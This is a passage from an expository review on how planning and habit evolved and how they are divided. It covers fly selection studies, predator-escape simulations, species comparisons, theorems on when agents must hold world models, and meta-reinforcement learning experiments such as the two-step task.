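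Eliassen and colleagues also simulated animals that were given the best threshold instead of having to learn it, and these got only slightly more food than the learners. Because a running average worked nearly as well as perfect information about the habitat, selection would have only weakly favored anything more sophisticated. The rule for updating τ has the same form as the rule by which a model-free rat updates its stored value for pressing a lever. However, the simulated animals ate only one kind of food and never stopped wanting it, so they would have gained nothing from knowing which action led to which food.

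### What the flies learned

The fly experiments don't show whether selection made the flies more goal-directed, because none included a devaluation test. A fly that avoids pineapple jelly might know that laying eggs there leads to a bitter taste it doesn't want. It might instead have a habit of turning away, or have come to dislike a smell that was paired with a bitter taste.

Kawecki regards egg-laying as a task in which flies learn from the results of their own actions. In the shaking task, the flies were only exposed to smells and shaken during training. Since the selected flies did better at both tasks, he suggests that evolution may improve both kinds of learning together. A simpler possibility is that the flies needed only Pavlovian learning for both tasks, because they could solve each by learning which smell came with something unpleasant.

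An experimenter could test whether selection for learning strengthened goal-directed control in flies by training selected and control flies to earn two foods with different actions in the same place, then devaluing one food. If it did, the selected flies should cut back on the action that earned the devalued food more than the control flies do. Using two actions in one place would prevent the flies from relying on a smell or location. Simulations have so far been a more practical way to study selection for planning itself.

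Such an experiment might have to start with newly evolved flies. According to Cognition on the Wing, the website of Dunlap's laboratory, the laboratory's evolved populations were lost when it shut down during the pandemic. At two weeks per generation, repeating 30 to 40 generations of selection would take 60 to 80 weeks.

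## Simulations and species comparisons on the evolution of planning

Selection for learning need not produce planning. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) investigated where planning would help an animal survive. They simulated a prey animal that had to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it, and compared prey that planned with prey that relied on habit.

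### Escaping a predator

The grid was 15 by 15 squares, and the shortest way to safety took 14 moves. The predator was one and a half times as fast as the prey on average. It pursued the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved more or less at random.

Before every move, the planning prey searched up to 5,000 imagined states by simulating sequences of its own possible moves and the predator's possible responses. With four directions to choose from, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences of six moves, so even the largest search reached only about six moves ahead.

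The habitual prey chose from a store of complete routes that had led to safety before. It then followed the chosen route to the end, whatever the predator did. If it survived, the route's weight, W, changed according to

W ← (WN + R) / (N + 1)

where R is the reward from that trial, which was larger for reaching safety sooner, and N is the number of trials already averaged into W. Routes with higher weights were more likely to be chosen again.

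In the first simulation, the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Searching more states improved survival more when the prey could see farther. But the habitual prey did about as well as the best planner at every visual range. Nearly all successful routes kept to the edge of the grid, so a prey that had such a route could repeat it without planning.

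The second simulation added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight. Mugan and MacIver measured the clutter by its entropy,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the fraction of squares with an obstacle. The table converts their entropy levels into numbers of obstacles.

| Clutter | Entropy | Obstacles on the 225 squares | Which prey survived more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | 0 to about 12 | No significant difference |
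| Middle | 0.4–0.6 | about 18 to 33 | The planner, clearly |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | about 43 to 71 | No significant difference |

With few obstacles, keeping to the edge still worked. With many, there were few ways through, so successful routes were again similar. With an intermediate number, the grid had both open and sheltered areas, and the best route depended on where the predator went. The planner hid behind obstacles in these grids, sometimes moving back and forth to stay out of sight. When Mugan and MacIver limited the planner's sight to five squares ahead in the grids with the most varied routes, it lost its advantage over a habitual prey with unrestricted sight. Planning helped only when the prey had several good options and could see far enough to choose between them.

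Even in patchy grids, prey that planned only some of the time survived about as often as prey that always planned. Mugan and MacIver built a hybrid that followed habits in poorly connected areas, such as corridors, and planned when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, such as clearings. Its survival rate did not differ significantly from the full-time planner's (p = 0.09), though a comparison of 46 grids could have missed a small disadvantage. Rats seem to do something similar in mazes. When they pause at a junction, brain activity that normally represents their current position instead represents a series of positions ahead of them.

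Vertebrates could see roughly 100 times farther once they moved onto land, about 380 million years ago. Mugan and MacIver matched their grids to natural habitats by the sizes of the gaps between obstacles, and found that planning outperformed habit in grids resembling land but not in those resembling seabeds or coral reefs. They suggest that savanna-like landscapes selected for planning. This is plausible, but gap size is only one of many differences between a reef and a savanna.

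### How far the simulation supports this

The stored routes came from the planner's successes with the 5,000-state search. This was a sensible way to keep differences in knowledge from affecting the comparison, but it also gave the habitual prey a much better start than trial and error would have. The results therefore show that good habits are enough in open and dense grids once an animal has them. An animal might still need to plan to discover those habits, especially when its first mistake could be fatal.

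In other ways the design put habits at a disadvantage. A capture did not lower a route's weight, so a route that worked one time in ten could end up with the same weight as an equally short one that worked nine times in ten. The habits were also unusually rigid, because they were routes that ignored the predator. A model-free animal could instead store a preferred move for each combination of its own position and the predator's, of which there are only about 50,000 on this grid. It could then dodge a visible predator without predicting anything, though it would need some memory of where a hidden one had gone. Planning beat the rigid routes in patchy grids, but it might not have beaten well-learned responses to the predator's movements.

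The prey also knew the map perfectly and had an accurate model of how the predator behaved. Mugan and MacIver explain in their supplement that simulating how the prey learned these things would have required many poorly justified assumptions. But a real animal with an inaccurate map can make plans that put it in danger. The predator also waited while the prey planned, and planning used no energy. Mugan and MacIver describe the algorithm as biologically infeasible and treat its performance as an upper limit on what animals could achieve.

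The simulation had no equivalent of a devaluation test, because safety was always the goal and never lost its value. It also didn't model evolution, because the prey did not reproduce or inherit a way of choosing. At most, it identifies conditions in which selection might favor planning.

### Simulations in which behavior evolves

Simulated animals readily evolve efficient ways of searching for food. Hills (2006), in *Animal Foraging and the Evolution of Goal-Directed Cognition*, gave simulated foragers three genes, which controlled how sharply they turned when on food, how sharply they turned when off it, and how long they took to switch between the two. Better foragers had more offspring. When food came in patches, the foragers evolved to turn sharply where they found food and to straighten their path after a while without any. They did not evolve this strategy when the location of one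 piece of food didn't help predict the location of the next.

Hills calls this kind of foraging goal-directed, but the forager does not need to know what its actions produce. Nothing in the three genes would make a forager leave a patch because the food there had become harmful.

No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have evolved planning. The closest is probably *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), which simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent had its own small neural network and passed a mutated copy to its offspring. The agents had no assigned objective, but had to collect water, energy and building material to survive and reproduce. They evolved to find food by sight, attack one another and make long trips inland. These behaviors emerged more reliably in larger worlds.

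These networks had no memory, so an agent could not form a plan and carry it out over several moves. It could make the trips inland without planning, by following a rule such as "go north when carrying plenty of water and south when short of it", because its sensors detected both its direction and its supplies.

Training by reward has come closer to producing planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), networks with a few hundred recurrent units, which retain information from one moment to the next, learned to return to food patches and to explore where they were uncertain, without being given a model of their environment. If networks this small can do this, brain size may limit planning less than it seems to. But returning to a patch is weaker evidence of planning than giving up a patch whose food has lost its value.

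### Comparing species

Rats, mice, monkeys and people have passed devaluation tests, but this is a narrow sample of animals, all rodents or primates. These two groups are fairly close relatives among mammals, so they could have inherited goal-directed control from a single ancestor that lived long after mammals separated from reptiles and birds. Testing more rodents would not show whether the ability is much older than that ancestor or whether it evolved more than once.

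Evidence from brain anatomy reaches further back in time but is harder to interpret. Nordli and Todd (2022), in *Embodied and embedded ecological rationality*, report that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, have almost the same functional layout in every living vertebrate. The last common ancestor of vertebrates lived more than half a billion years ago. Mugan and MacIver infer from this shared layout that habits evolved very early. However, the basal ganglia include the striatum, which in rats supports both habits and goal-directed action, so finding the same layout in a lamprey doesn't show which of the two it has.

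Hills argues from evidence about dopamine that a mechanism for searching for food was later adapted for pursuing goals in thought. In worms, insects and vertebrates, dopamine helps keep an animal searching where it has just found food. In mammals, it also responds to signs that a reward is coming. Hills may be right, but a model-free animal also expects reward without expecting any particular food, so the dopamine evidence doesn't show when animals began to represent specific outcomes.

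The lack of evidence that reptiles plan is a problem for the idea that life on land selected for planning, since many reptiles have good eyesight and live in the same patchy habitats as mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver offer three possible explanations: few people have looked, grass may block the view of an animal so close to the ground, or reptile brains may be too small and cold for such demanding computation. With so many possible explanations, reptiles provide little evidence either way. Jumping spiders fit the idea better, since they see far more sharply than most insects and show signs of planning when they stalk other spiders.

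If spiders do plan, they almost certainly evolved the ability separately from mammals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) notes in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* that evolution branches, though it is tempting to arrange the stages of cognition in a line. He still thinks it is worth asking whether some important inventions have a natural order.

Observations in the wild cover more species but seldom reveal how an animal chose its action. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, describe a rhesus monkey, 84J, the only one in a troop of about 1,000 seen opening coconuts. It carries them to a concrete dock, the hardest flat surface on the island, and throws them down in a particular way. The monkey may have worked this out, or a dropped coconut may once have broken there by chance.

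Planning may be rare because most animals manage without it and because a larger brain uses more energy. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* reports that the males plan their travel a day ahead, but also notes that inborn rules can schedule even a long migration almost perfectly.

### Why represent a goal?

In 1996 the philosopher Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis, that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. The simulations suggest that the complexity has to be of a kind the animal can detect and use. Planners had no advantage in the densest grids, which had the most obstacles, and a world that changes too unpredictably does not even favor learning. Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, defends a version of the thesis that separates complex behavior from complex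 mechanisms. The distinction is useful because the agents that travelled inland behaved in elaborate ways but had very simple networks.

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) concentrates on "decoupled" representations, which are not tied to one response. A vervet monkey that recognizes an eagle may hide, prepare to fight or become more alert, whereas a frog that sees a fly only snaps at it. Sterelny suspected that truly decoupled representations evolved late, perhaps when great apes began to keep track of what others were thinking. He also suspected that preferences, as opposed to simple drives such as thirst, may exist only in humans and their extinct relatives.

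Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, replied that the monkey might have a separate fixed response for an eagle at each distance. He proposed instead that a representation is decoupled if it leads to different behavior depending on what the animal wants. For example, an animal that sees a tree might sit in its shade when hot but climb it for fruit when hungry. By this criterion, rats have decoupled representations, because they can learn which outcome a response produces, and decoupling is much older than the great apes.

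The devaluation experiments support Papineau's claim about rats, but his criterion is easier to meet than the one used in the experiments. An animal could meet his with an inborn rule to climb when hungry and sit when hot, without knowing what either action leads to. Devaluing one food and not another would reveal such a rule.

Papineau had earlier looked for a sharper distinction between people and animals. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), he argued that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have used to reach an end, whereas people can learn new means by observation. *Human Minds* illustrates the supposed limit with a primate that shakes apple trees when hungry and throws apples at predators. If a predator appeared when there were no apples on the ground, an animal with only those two learned responses would not shake a tree, because nothing connects the predator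 with shaking.

But he rejects the general claim. A dog that has learned that a bell precedes food will approach when it hears the bell, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by doing so. Simple association has combined two pieces of information to produce new behavior. He then tries several stricter definitions of means-end reasoning and finds animals that meet each of them.

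Rats in devaluation tests also combine facts that they learned separately, but they respond by doing less of something familiar, while the apple-tree problem requires a new use for an old action. An experimenter could teach an animal to obtain a tool with one action, teach it separately to remove a threat with the tool, and then present the threat without the tool. The first trial would matter most, since the animal could learn from success after that.

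In *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, Schulz argues that the main benefit of representing goals is efficiency. An animal that doesn't represent goals must store responses to many different situations. If it knows 20 places to find a certain fruit and the fruit becomes poisonous, it may have to change 20 stored responses, while an animal that represents the fruit as its goal has to change only one value. Representing goals is slower and takes attention, so Schulz expects it to evolve where the right response depends on many cues, changes often and is fairly easy to compute.

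Schulz differs on that last condition from Mugan and MacIver, whose planner gained most where good choices took a lot of computation. Unlike Sterelny, Schulz also holds that representation mostly lets animals do the same things better, not do new things. When the philosopher Shannon Spaulding questioned this, Schulz conceded that some decisions about causes are hard to make by reflex, but maintained that an animal that learned quickly enough could imitate them.

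Such accounts make different predictions, though they are easier to invent than to test. *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, Browne's review of Sterelny's book, opens by quoting a dismissal of whole books on the subject as "a mixture of pure speculation and inventive stories". A simulation could let both stored responses and planning evolve, and separately vary the fitness penalties for memory and computation and how often outcomes change in value. If planning evolved even where memory carried no penalty and stored responses never needed changing, efficiency could not be the whole explanation. Devaluation tests on closely related species from open, patchy and dense habitats would show whether goal-directed control is more common where Mugan and MacIver expect it.

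## Mathematical results on when planning pays and what it requires

In the predator simulations, habits did as well as planning wherever the same kind of route kept working. The general mathematical reason is that an agent can earn the maximum reward without representing any outcome if the task never changes and the agent can see everything relevant to it.

### One fixed task

Mathematicians describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Let V(s) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. Then

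V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The right-hand side doesn't depend on how the agent reached s, so an action that is best there on one visit is best on every visit. With a finite number of states and actions, a table listing one best action for each state therefore earns as much reward as any planner.

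Planning, trial and error, or natural selection could fill in the table. The finished table lists what to do in each state, but not what will happen next. An agent that cannot observe the full state may also need a memory, but it can respond to what it remembers in the same fixed way.

A good table, which assigns an action to each state, carries some information about its environment, since the best table for one environment would be wrong in most others. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. Suppose an observer knows only that an environment has n states and m actions, and then learns which table is optimal. There are mⁿ possible tables, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so the observer gains exactly n log₂ m bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about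 46 bits, or the answers to 46 yes-or-no questions. Fully describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state, provided some states are better than others.

### When the wanted outcome varies

A table can accommodate changing goals if each entry specifies the goal as well as the situation. A rat could have one entry for the lever when it is hungry and another for when it is full. With m situations and k possible goals, the table may need up to m × k entries, because the best action can differ for every combination. A planner instead learns what each action does in each situation and reuses that knowledge for every goal.

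In a town with 100 junctions, where an animal can leave each one in four directions and food may be at any of 50 of them, the planner has to learn 400 facts, one for each direction at each junction.

| Places where food may be | Entries in the lookup table | Facts in the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 400 |

With only one feeding place, the lookup table is a quarter of the size of the model and takes no computation to use. With 50 places, the table is more than twelve times as large as the model. If food then appears at a 51st junction, the planner can go straight there once it knows where the food is, while the lookup animal may need 100 new entries. If a street closes, the planner updates what it knows about that street, but the lookup animal may have to relearn its route to many places.

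An animal that has practiced reaching every feeding place from every junction can fill in all 5,000 entries, and it will then behave exactly like the planner on that map. It would even pass a devaluation test if it had practiced reaching the new goal. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to test a combination of situation and goal that the animal has never practiced. Adams and Dickinson's test met this condition because their rats had never been at the lever while disliking what it produced.

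The m × k figure is an upper limit, because one rule can replace many entries. For example, the rule "head towards the food" would work well in a town with regular streets, even for places the animal had never visited. So success with a new goal doesn't prove planning either, unless simple rules like this would fail.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that an agent's predictions cannot make its choices more accurate than the best rule for choosing directly from the same information, because the agent computes its predictions from that information. The theorem puts no limit on the size of the rules it compares. A planner gains because it has less to learn and store, which matters most when experience is scarce.

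### Dividing control between habit and planning

If planning is useful only some of the time, an animal capable of both planning and habit needs some way to choose between them. In the proposal by Daw and colleagues mentioned earlier, the system with the more certain estimates takes control. Early in training, planning makes better use of a few experiences because each one improves a model used for many decisions. Stored values improve more slowly but eventually become accurate, while planning keeps introducing errors by chaining estimates together and taking shortcuts. The theory therefore predicts that overtraining produces habits in simple tasks. Planning should last longer when an animal has two actions for two foods, since it has less experience of each, and this fits the experiments with two levers.

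In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011), what matters is time. Planning is worthwhile if

expected gain from a better choice > average reward rate × time spent planning

An animal that earns two pellets a minute loses about a tenth of a pellet by planning for three seconds, so it should plan only if it expects to gain more than that. As training makes its stored values reliable, planning becomes less likely to change its choice, and the animal should stop planning. But if two actions are almost equally good, a small error in their stored values could make the worse one look better, so planning can remain worthwhile after long training.

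The same formula implies that habits should form sooner when food comes more often, because time is then worth more. Hu and colleagues found this in their first experiment with two levers, but Garr and colleagues found that devaluation had an effect only when food came often.

In 2016, Keramati and colleagues proposed that an agent can plan a few steps ahead and use stored values for later steps. Long training might then shorten the planning without ending it. This would fit the overtrained mice that kept pressing for a noxious reward but immediately changed their licking, which is only one step from the reward.

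In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) propose that the brain chooses between a model-free (habitual) system and a model-based (planning) system by tracking how much reward each earns and subtracting an amount for the mental effort of planning. They describe a game in which people choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time, and the aliens on each planet sometimes hand over treasure. Suppose a player's ship lands on the planet it visits less often, and the player finds treasure there. A model-free player picks the same ship again because that choice was rewarded, while a model-based player picks the other ship because it is more likely to fly to that planet.

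In one game used to study planning, people mix planning with model-free choice. When they also had to hold numbers in memory, they showed almost no sign of planning, which suggests that planning uses limited mental resources. But in simulations of the game, planners earned no more than model-free players. Planning in this game therefore takes effort without increasing earnings, so the game is a poor test of whether people plan when planning is worth the effort.

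On this account, long training produces a habit only if it removes the planner's advantage. It usually will in a constant task, because stored values come to guide choices as well as planning does. If the wanted outcome keeps changing, the advantage remains and no amount of training should produce a habit.

*Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (Han, Doya and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that blends habitual and goal-directed control instead of choosing between them. The agent forms a habitual intention from what it sees, and a goal-directed one by searching for an intention that its internal model predicts will lead to the goal. It then acts on a weighted average of the two. Each intention's weight is 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty. If both standard deviations start at 0.5 and practice reduces the habitual one to 0.1, the habit's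 share of the weight rises from half to about 96%. A further term penalizes differences between the two intentions, so habits also narrow the search for a plan.

Han and colleagues trained simulated robots to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, then made the right exit the goal. Most robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched exits within the first two trials, but fewer did after 160,000 or 320,000 steps. When training continued after the change, the goal-directed part of the heavily trained robots also took longer to adapt, so their persistence did not come only from habit. The test was easier than a rat's in one respect, because the experimenters gave the robot an image of its new goal.

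All these theories are meant to explain why overtraining makes behavior insensitive to its outcome, an effect that experiments do not reliably find. They can accommodate many of the exceptions, but often only with suitable assumptions, which nobody tested by measurement, about how uncertain the animal was or how much time or effort planning took. They have the most difficulty explaining why rats in some experiments became more sensitive to devaluation with training. The theories generally assume that an animal learns what its actions do before it forms accurate stored values for them, which may be wrong when food is rare and arrives long after most lever presses.

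### Habits without stored values

These theories mostly treat a habit as a stored value learned from reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, argue that a habit stores no value at all and grows simply because the animal repeats an action. In their model, each action in a situation has a habit strength H, which changes after every choice:

for the action taken: H ← H + α(1 − H)

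for every other action: H ← H − αH

Here α is again a learning rate, and reward appears in neither rule. Goal-directed control first leads the animal to choose rewarding actions, and repetition then turns them into habits. A model-free rat that kept getting spoiled pellets would eventually stop pressing, but a habit in Miller and colleagues' model would get stronger with every press, so something else would have to stop it.

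Repetition alone cannot explain why rats are more goal-directed on ratio schedules, where they press faster and should therefore form stronger habits. Miller and colleagues deal with this by giving goal-directed control more weight when actions strongly affect reward, an idea close to rate correlation theory. Their account also does not easily explain Adams's evidence that eating pellets mattered more than pressing.

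Newer evidence from the brain supports the idea that repetition has its own teaching signal. Dopamine is best known for signaling the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose between two responses according to a sound. They found dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum that reflected how unexpected the mouse's own movement was. They manipulated this activity and showed that it strengthens whatever link between sound and movement the mouse repeats. It could not teach the mouse which response earned a reward, so it had to work alongside the dopamine signal for reward.

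This is good evidence for a mechanism that could build habits without values, but it does not establish that this mechanism is why overtrained rats press for spoiled food. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, the human study of practiced sequences mentioned earlier, also supports a role for repetition. Models in which a habit grew with the number of repetitions fit people's responses better than models without this feature.

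Dopamine also seems to help animals learn facts that have no immediate value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats learned that one neutral cue followed another before either was linked to food. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as in predicting reward. An animal could build a model of its environment by learning which cues follow others, so dopamine cannot be only a signal for model-free learning.

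If Miller and colleagues are right that habit and model-free control are different, an animal that fails a devaluation test could be using stored values or merely repeating past actions, and the test would not show which.

### Adapting to a changed environment

The lookup example shows that a model can be useful. Two theorems give conditions under which an agent must learn something equivalent to a model to do well.

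Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose goal stays the same while its environment changes. The agent sees some facts about the environment and makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and the environment. The theorem requires that the decision does not alter the environment, as when a doctor diagnoses a patient, and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. The agent must do well after any of a very large set of changes, including changes to facts it cannot see. It knows which change has occurred, but it cannot practice in the new conditions.

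If the agent always decides optimally, its decisions reveal the complete network of causes behind its reward and all the associated probabilities. If its expected reward falls short of the best possible by up to δ, its decisions reveal an approximate network whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a cause that makes the reward more variable without changing its average and so never affects the best decision.

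The proof uses the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor should treat everyone if more than half the patients are ill. Contaminated water makes an unknown fraction x of the people who drink it ill, and a vaccine protects everyone who gets it. If a fraction p of the patients drank the water and the rest had the vaccine, the doctor should start treating when p × x passes 0.5. A doctor who switches at p = 0.625 must in effect know that x is 0.8. An observer can reconstruct the whole causal network from the decisions alone by varying the mixture for each cause in turn.

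### Pursuing many goals

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It is therefore closer to outcome devaluation, while the first is closer to contingency degradation. The paper appeared at a conference as *General agents need world models*.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, it must follow fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to see its state and get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may consist of several subgoals in order. The largest number of subgoals in a sequence is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer who can see what the agent does with different goals can then estimate every transition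 probability P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent has δ = 0.1 and n = 101. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, if it can handle goals of depth 901. The bound is weak for rare events. If a transition happens 5% of the time, the error could be about three percentage points even for a perfect agent with n = 101.

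In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a lever gives a pellet on 5% of presses, and the agent must press it 100 times. Before starting, it commits to one of two goals: getting at most r pellets, or getting more than r. If r is 4, "more than 4" is the better bet, and if r is 5, "at most 5" is better. A perfect agent switches goals between r = 4 and r = 5, which reveals that it expects about 5 pellets in 100 presses. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

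Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. If a goal must be reached immediately after the next action, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to reach it. It would choose a lever over a chain whether their chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal how large the probabilities are. A rat that presses once for an immediate pellet faces a similar problem, so the theorem does not explain why rats pass devaluation tests.

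In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of their result that requires only good average performance and allows agents to act partly at random. For bets in which the better side wins at least 75% of the time, an agent that falls 2% short of the best success rate chooses the wrong side at most 3% of the time. Nayebi also showed that an agent that cannot see the full state must remember enough to distinguish histories with different consequences.

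*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also removed the assumptions that the agent observes its whole environment and never chooses at random, and showed that the agent need not master as many goals. So an agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by acting at random, although its behavior then reveals the environment less precisely.

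How much an agent must know still depends on what it has to do. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between two things when none of its goals depend on the difference. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that an agent needs only a partial model to achieve a limited set of results, as long as the model covers the relevant actions and situations. A robot that stacks blocks, for example, has to know what happens when it grips a block, but not what happens elsewhere in the room.

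Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain how planning and other human abilities evolved without special pressures such as complex social life. In their account, animals that had to succeed at many tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure was fatal, would have needed a world model. This argument seems too quick, because the theorem assumes an animal that can already handle many long sequences of goals, and biologists want to know why any species came under pressure to do that. The theorem also excludes death, because it assumes that an animal can always return to its earlier states.

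### World models and lasting goals

The theorems concern the information in an agent's behavior. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would meet the conditions of their theorem, and an observer could extract a model of the environment from it even though the table never predicts anything. A real agent could hardly learn such a table entry by entry, so planning or some other form of generalization is more likely in practice, but this inference depends on limits on memory and training that the theorem does not include.

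The theorems also don't show that a capable agent has goals of its own. In the 2025 theorem, the goal comes from outside and can change from one trial to the next. Similarly, a car's navigation system has a detailed map and can plan a route to any address, but it stops routing to one address when the driver enters another. In the 2024 theorem, the agent's objective stays the same, but Richens and Everitt assume this at the start.

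A world model would help an agent with a lasting goal get around obstacles, but the goal has to come from something else, such as the way natural selection or training rewarded the agent. Both theorems describe what an agent must have learned by the time it performs well, not the process that trained it.

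## Meta-reinforcement learning as an evolution-like outer loop

Meta-reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a neural network on many related tasks until it can learn a new one without any change to its weights. Natural selection did something similar when it produced animals that learn within their lifetimes, but with neural networks, researchers can choose the training conditions and inspect the result.

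### How the training works

The network must be recurrent, so that its activity can serve as a memory. Suppose it has to choose repeatedly between two levers that pay out with different probabilities. Training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a new task at random, here a new pair of probabilities, and resets the network's activity.
2. The network chooses a lever, then receives its last action and the resulting reward as input.
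3. It goes on choosing for the rest of the episode, perhaps 100 times, while the probabilities stay the same.
4. The training algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make choices that earned more than expected more likely, and the next episode begins with a new task.

A network that always chose the left lever would do well in only about half the episodes. To do well in nearly all of them, it must try both levers and use the results, which only its activity can carry from one choice to the next.

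If x is what the network observes, a its action, r its reward and θ its weights, its activity h changes at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}; θ)

Training looks for the weights that maximize

J(θ) = E_{m∼D} [ E( Σ γᵗ r_t | m, θ ) ]

The inner expectation is the network's average total reward in a single task m, with later rewards discounted by γ. The outer expectation averages this over tasks drawn from the task distribution D.

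| In training | In the comparison with evolution |
|---|---|
| Task distribution D | The environments that successive generations meet |
| Weights θ | Inherited traits |
| Adjusting θ to raise J | Natural selection (the outer loop) |
| One episode | One lifetime |
| Changes in activity h | Learning within a lifetime (the inner loop) |

After training, researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks, so any improvement during an episode must come from the network's activity. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the two loops are separate only in theory, since a single network contains both.

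### The first experiments

In November 2016, two teams published the method, in which recurrent networks receive only a reward as feedback. Hochreiter and colleagues had trained recurrent networks in a similar way in 2001, but those networks received the correct answer after each guess.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 20,000 two-lever episodes. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new episodes than two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, though more than the optimal method. When they removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance.

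They also used a task in which the network chose among eleven levers five times. One lever gave a reward of 5 and nine gave 1. The last gave at most 1, but the amount revealed which lever gave 5. Using this informative lever first yields an average total of 20.55, compared with 11 for searching the other levers one by one. The trained network used the informative lever first.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, let a network attempt each task several times before giving it a new one, and carried its activity over from one attempt to the next. In randomly generated tasks with ten states and five actions, the network earned 156 points over ten attempts, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 attempts, the network earned 1,914 points, compared with 1,974 for the best hand-designed algorithm.

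The network also fell short on a problem with 50 levers and 500 choices. When Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate a near-optimal algorithm, it matched that algorithm's performance. So the network was capable of the better strategy, but training by reward had not produced it.

The DeepMind team applied the method to a classic experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. Harlow gave monkeys a choice between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. With practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to know which object to choose. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained 50 networks on a version with pictures, and 14 of them learned to do the same with pictures they had never seen. The other 36 had the same design and task distribution but different random starting points, so that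 design and task distribution did not guarantee a fully successful learner.

The inner loop can also learn much faster than the outer loop. In another of the 2018 simulations, the outer loop's learning rate was 0.00005, but the trained network adjusted its choices at rates orders of magnitude higher. Like people, it adjusted faster when the payoffs were unstable.

### The two-step task

The best-known result concerns a version of the spaceship game described earlier, which psychologists call the two-step task. In the 2018 version, the left action led to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 with probability 0.2, and the right action did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, but before each trial there was a 2.5% chance that the two states would swap reward probabilities.

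The table shows what different agents tend to do after choosing left. The lookup rule in the last column is explained below.

| Where left led | Reward? | Model-free agent | Planner | Lookup rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (usual) | Yes | Left | Left | Left |
| State 2 (rare) | Yes | Left | Right | Right |
| State 1 (usual) | No | Right | Right | Right |
| State 2 (rare) | No | Right | Left | Left |

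Wang and colleagues used a model-free algorithm to train a network of 48 memory units for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, and repeated the training from eight random starting points. When tested with frozen weights, the networks showed the choice pattern expected of a planner, as rats do in a similar experiment. The model-free outer loop thus produced an inner loop that behaved as if it were model-based.

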